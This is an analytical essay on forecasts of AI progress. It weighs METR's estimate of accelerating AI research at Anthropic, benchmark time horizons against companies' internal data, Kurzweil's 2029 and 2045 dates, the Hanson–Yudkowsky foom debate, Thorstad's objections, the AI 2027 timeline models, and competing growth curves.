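*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase in speed. If so, AI alone had made progress more than 1.5 times as fast, or more than 1.15 times as fast at the bottom of the range. METR saw no bottleneck or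 strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

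The published part relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Mowshowitz grants that, using public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration look more continuous. But points on such an index need not represent equal improvements, so a doubling in points per year could overstate or understate the change in ability.

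Other measures of the speed-up come from researchers' work. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models of how code contributes to research and concluded that AI agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when writing another thousand lines takes almost no effort. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

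OpenAI drew a more cautious conclusion from similar figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to rise less than these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

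Google's statements differ on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

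Both statements could be true. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law at a constant pace, because improvements became harder to find. If the same is happening in AI, help from AI systems could be what keeps Google's index rising steadily. Their contribution would then be large but only just enough to offset the growing difficulty, so the index would not rise any faster.

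Even if the pace at Anthropic really did double, that wouldn't establish the sign of e, the exponent that determines whether growth keeps accelerating. If AI assistants double what researchers can do and then stop improving, the pace doubles once and stays there. Growth keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next by more than the added difficulty slows it down. A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether that is happening, especially when computing budgets were also growing.

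### Shorter horizons on real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. One benchmark-based estimate of the horizon at 80 percent success was 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

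The companies' own reports support the direction of this claim. In November, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), described performance as uneven. According to Newsroom America, it found that OpenAI's models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks. Google's need for human help with most code changes is consistent with these results.

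The size of the gap is less certain. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on a capability index into horizons, not from a METR measurement. The figure is well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its older tasks unreliable. It is also for the best model then available from any company. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, so about a factor of four in the headline ratios comes from comparing different models.

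METR had warned about several other causes of the gap before Naam wrote. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and need no knowledge of a particular company. An employee who knows the project may finish a task in 15 minutes that would take a newcomer hours, and METR's human completion times are closer to the newcomer's. METR also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

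Critics suggested another possible explanation, that some real tasks are impossible for the AI, perhaps because it lacks a password or the request makes no sense. The 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to this. On METR's curve with b equal to 1, a system reaches 80 percent success on tasks a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible at every length, it must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which requires tasks a sixteenth as long as that 50 percent horizon. If a fifth or more are impossible, no task is short enough, so the 80 percent horizon is zero.

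Impossible tasks can explain a short horizon but not slow growth, because a constant share of them reduces every horizon by the same factor. Tasks that get harder over time could explain both. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people assign harder problems as the systems improve, the success rate on real work can stay nearly flat while ability rises. This explanation of OpenAI's figures is a guess, and four months is a short period for measuring any trend.

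Naam's objection is strongest against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over to an AI system. METR draws the same distinction in its own note and adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. The objection is weaker as evidence that progress has been slow, because the internal series are short and their tasks can change.

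### What seven years can show about a very old trend

The AI record covers only seven years but contains more growth than some longer records. The time horizon doubled about 14 to 16 times from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, while functional genomes doubled only about ten times in the 3.4 billion years covered by Sharov's five points. For finding the curve within one stage, seven years of fast growth can be as informative as billions of years of slow growth.

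METR's measurements are only weak evidence for a law of acceleration across stages, because all the models it tests belong to one stage. They add a single doubling time to compare with those for genomes, brains and economies. That doubling time is shorter than the earlier ones, as the law requires, but anything shorter than a few decades would have met that requirement, and nobody derived a figure of four or seven months from the earlier history.

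New technologies also tend to improve quickly at first. The official airspeed record rose from about 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 204 in 1913, doubling about every three years. It reached about 3,530 kilometres an hour in 1976, after doubling every 15 years on average, and has not risen since. Comparing the first seven years of AI horizons with 3.4 billion years of genomes therefore cannot separate the effect of a new carrier of information from the effect of measuring a technology early in its development.

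The time horizon also uses the time people take on a task as its unit, so METR can compare AI systems with experts only on tasks that experts can finish. Timing people on jobs that last weeks or months becomes expensive. If AI systems start to solve problems that no person can, measuring further growth will require another unit.

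## What the long record adds to forecasts of machine intelligence

Some forecasters of machine intelligence rely only on recent measurements of AI systems. Others also appeal to evolution and human history. This longer record would be useful if it supplied a date, or at least a growth curve that recent data can't provide.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the technological singularity to come in 2045. He gets both dates mainly from the price of computing and the capacity of the human brain.

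AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil calculated that the singularity would come in 2045. He puts a brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains have 10²⁶. He expects $1,000 to buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's new computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is what Kurzweil calls the singularity.

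Kurzweil dates the singularity to when one year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains, but the choice of a billion is arbitrary. On his figures, a year's new computers will match all human brains by the early 2030s, and using that threshold would bring the singularity forward by more than a decade. He judges that matching all human brains would not change human capability profoundly enough, but AI Impacts finds it unclear why the later event would be disruptive and the earlier one would not.

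The price forecast matters just as much. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil's appendix to his 2005 book, gives a formula in which $1,000 does not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until 2049. If speed per dollar instead doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, a trillion dollars in 2045 will buy only about nine times the capacity of all human brains.

The 2029 date also depends on software. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and predicted that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to then add the brain's methods to their own. Neuroscientists did not have such models by 2025. Engineers build today's AI systems by training neural networks on text and tasks, which requires little knowledge of how brains work.

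The brain's capacity is also uncertain. Kurzweil's 2005 figure is 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but he mentions estimates 100 times lower, and his appendix gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the details of every connection. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ takes about 17 doublings, or 28 years at the recent pace. In an interview with Science Friday, he said he had arrived at 2029 by assuming that human abilities need about a trillion calculations per second. If he meant a trillion per dollar, as on his chart, $1,000 would buy a tenth of his 2005 figure. If he meant a trillion in total, his requirement has fallen by a factor of 10,000 while the date has stayed the same.

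Kurzweil's calculation of both dates does not depend on any milestone before 1900. He uses the longer record to support the law of accelerating returns, which, if true, would give some reason to expect a successor to the silicon chip. But genomes did not grow at a steadily rising pace, and computing power per dollar doubles no faster now than it did in the 1950s.

Even Kurzweil's choice of curve rests on technology. In his appendix, he rejects the hyperbola because infinite knowledge seems implausible with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the computing data fit a double exponential. He also suggests that knowledge may behave like a network, whose value to each user rises roughly with the logarithm of its size. The growth rate of knowledge would then rise with the logarithm of knowledge, producing a double exponential even without growing budgets.

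### How the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil has not changed his dates, but he has made the target harder. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in an interview that AI would not yet convince people in 2026 but might in 2027 or 2028, and that he still predicted 2029. He once bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must seem human in conversation. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* reports that he now requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them.

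The forecast looks good in late 2026. AI systems already complete programming jobs that take experts a working day, and some forecasters expect them to surpass experts at nearly everything before 2029. The economist John Quiggin disagrees. His post *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In the review, he identifies Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's argument.

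If Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 proves right, it will be partly for the wrong reasons. A thousand dollars bought far less computing in 2023 than he had predicted, and nobody reverse-engineered the brain. AI companies made up for the expensive hardware by spending billions of dollars on it. A correct date would be to Kurzweil's credit, but it would be weak evidence for a law of exponential growth that spans physics, biology and machines.

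### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the next transition

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what history implies about machine intelligence. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden local jump in an AI's abilities, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10 percent.

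Hanson extrapolated from his series of growth modes and expected the next transition to bring an economy that doubled in between a week and a month. He also gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky, in *The Weak Inside View*, objected to extending a trend when its causes are about to change. House prices rose for years and then fell, though their causes changed much less than the causes of technological progress would change with machine intelligence. Moore's law came from engineers whose brains all ran at the same speed. If minds that think a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, regardless of the old trend.

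Yudkowsky supported this with his own account of history, based on search. A star that burns for a long time does not make the next star more likely to do so, and for billions of years nothing in the universe accumulated improvements. This changed with the first molecule that copied itself. Some of its faulty copies were better at copying, and further variation started from these. Nobody could have predicted animals such as squirrels by extending the trends of the lifeless universe.

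Yudkowsky then distinguished what a search improves from the process that does the searching. Natural selection improves animals, which rarely improve the selection process in return. The main exceptions, such as cells and sex, were so important that biologists use them to divide the history of life. Likewise, people improve their science and tools, but their brains have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the process that does the searching. He therefore thought Hanson should plot results against the amount of thought or selection that went into them, rather than against time.

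This explains why old growth rates might not apply, but it doesn't show that the new rate would be high, because each further improvement might require exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answered that selection pressure on our ancestors had been roughly constant, and that equal gains in intelligence had not taken exponentially longer. The fossils are consistent with this, since brains grew faster in later hominin species. But brain size is a poor guide to ability, and the growth eventually stopped. The fossils are also evidence of how well selection improves brains, which may differ from how well a mind can improve its own design.

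Hanson compared the record with Yudkowsky's view that changes to the search process matter most. If that view is right, the greatest accelerations should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson counted five dramatic events in the early fossil record, of which perhaps two matched the second group. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor, but on Yudkowsky's view the arrival of humans should have had a far larger effect than the other two because it brought culture. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming but did not cause it, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

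Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and that he had not thought of farming when he listed the major innovations. He thought farming mattered mainly because it fed more people, who could then think of more things. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to the search process to cause an acceleration if such changes had not caused the past ones.

Yudkowsky has little support from history, so his case depends on the direct argument that faster and better researchers make faster progress. But Hanson's numbers are hardly firmer, because they rest on so few past transitions. Yudkowsky also found it strange to predict the same doubling time whether the next innovation was a self-improving machine or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his figure was an estimate across all the possibilities, not a claim that each would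 have the same effect.

Later events did not closely match either man's forecast. Hanson had expected engineers to copy human brains into computers before anyone wrote an intelligent program by hand. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and that Christiano has since taken over arguing for gradual change. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic took many months, which is slow by Yudkowsky's standard, although his prediction was about more capable systems than today's.

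Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restated the dispute in terms of returns, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve its hardware and algorithms. Suppose each improvement makes possible another k times as large. If k is 0.5, the improvements add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, they keep getting larger for as long as k stays above 1. How fast the mind improves also depends on how long each step takes.

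The paper discussed evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs, and conflicting interpretations of it. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would rule it out. This was better than arguing over which past event most resembled AI, but the record contained no mind that had redesigned itself, so nobody could measure k directly.

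### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that even fast exponential growth takes time. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Many supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which would have to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. World population grew hyperbolically for a time and then slowed.

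Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a similar slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks such as the supply of chips or energy may hold back the rest of the work. Better hardware also seems to produce less than proportional gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

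Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings, but this argument depends on the unit. A chess rating is roughly a logarithm of the odds of beating a given opponent, so linear gains in ratings mean exponential gains in those odds. METR's results similarly look exponential when measured in minutes of expert work but linear when measured in ability scores.

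Readers raised other objections under *Summary*, a condensed version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One replied that research can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of an AI's ability takes 20 percent more research than the last but makes its research 50 percent faster, each doubling still takes less time than the one before. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is relevant, but it doesn't settle whether AI research would accelerate, because his examples come from fields where the researchers' own abilities improved little.

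The same reader argued that hyperbolic growth is hardly an extraordinary claim, since Roodman had found it in economic history. This reply is weaker because the evidence for a hyperbola before 1500 is poor, and growth since about 1960 has fallen below Roodman's curve.

Another reader asked why the growth would have to last if a few days of it could produce machines that people no longer control. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but did not mark a break in history. They were partly arguing about different things. A machine that outperforms every human researcher would matter enormously even if its abilities then levelled off, but it would not confirm a prediction of growth through many orders of magnitude.

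An older argument for a plateau shows how much such conclusions depend on the model. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet imagined a field with a fixed pool of discoveries, in which each new researcher takes the best ones left. In his simulation, the first researcher made contributions worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that the value of discoveries falls exponentially and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. But these three values do not fall by a constant factor, and a fixed pool makes some plateau inevitable. He also described progress in AI as slow and linear, about two months before AlexNet transformed image recognition.

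### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Part of the scenario's supporting model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons and assigned about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

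The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. In the model, the AI's horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings together take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. This date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond at the start would reach an infinite horizon on the same date. The group had no strong evidence for the 10 percent.

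To show how little METR's data restricted the choice of curve, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers. The two were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agreed that many curves fit the data and acknowledged several errors. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few of the group's own, moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman programmer from August 2027 to November 2029. The group still defended faster-than-exponential growth, partly because long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards, but it doesn't show when or by how much.

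In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

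Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From it they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a probability of under 4 percent. They then used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
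| Extend researchers' reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

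All of these methods use recent evidence about AI and AI research. The full model includes the feedback that Kurzweil described, but applies it only to AI research. The dates in the table would not change even if biologists proved that genome growth had been slowing for three billion years.

Several of the methods depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR's estimate also had a wide range. Under the full model, the observed acceleration was very unlikely, which suggests that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues say so but could not determine why. Their forecasts have moved by years within months, as expected when forecasts depend mostly on a few recent measurements.

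### Four curves from the same present

World output suits a comparison of growth curves because estimates of it go back thousands of years. The curves in the table begin at 100 at the start of 2027, with an assumed initial growth rate of 3.5 percent a year, roughly the average this century. The hyperbola uses Roodman's feedback exponent of 0.55, and the logistic curve has a ceiling at twice today's output. A new growth mode begins in 2030, an illustrative date. Hanson's estimates of its doubling time ranged from days to four years, so the table includes doubling times of one month and four years.

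| Start of year | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 107 | 115 | 123 | 132 |
| Hyperbola, infinite around 2080 | 100 | 107 | 115 | 124 | 135 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 200 | 100 | 107 | 114 | 120 | 127 |
| New mode, doubling every four years | 100 | 107 | 132 | 187 | 264 |
| New mode, doubling every month | 100 | 107 | 450,000 | 8 × 10¹² | 10²⁰ |

The exponential, the hyperbola and the logistic curve differ by only 8 points in 2035, less than two years of growth, so a recession could hide the difference. The new growth mode soon exceeds all three, and with monthly doublings it reaches totals that no economy on Earth could produce.

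Data from before 1900 barely help to choose among the first three. Garfinkel's estimate from population before 1700 is consistent with feedback exponents between about −0.2 and 0.5. Across that range, the forecast for 2035 varies only from 131 to 134, even though one end implies that output becomes infinite in about 2085 and the other implies that it never does. Old data are even less useful for detecting a ceiling. Output in 1900 was roughly a ninetieth of today's, so a ceiling at twice today's level would have lowered the growth rate then only from 2 percent a year to about 1.99.

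The long record yields a distinctive prediction if one also accepts the end date Roodman fitted to it. A hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2047 would take output to about 250 by 2035. But on that curve, output would already be growing about 9 percent a year, and the world economy is growing less than half as fast.

Older history is more useful for the last two rows. Farming and industry each brought far faster growth than before, so there is no good reason to treat 3.5 percent a year as permanent. But two transitions are too few to show when a third will come or how fast it will be.

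The choice of curve matters much more for AI systems because they improve so quickly. World output completes less than half a doubling by 2035 on the exponential in the table. A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles 24 times by then and grows about 17-million-fold. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in the spring of 2030. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling a thousand times its present length, it almost stops growing by 2032. No record from before 1900 can distinguish these cases, but a few more years of measurements could.
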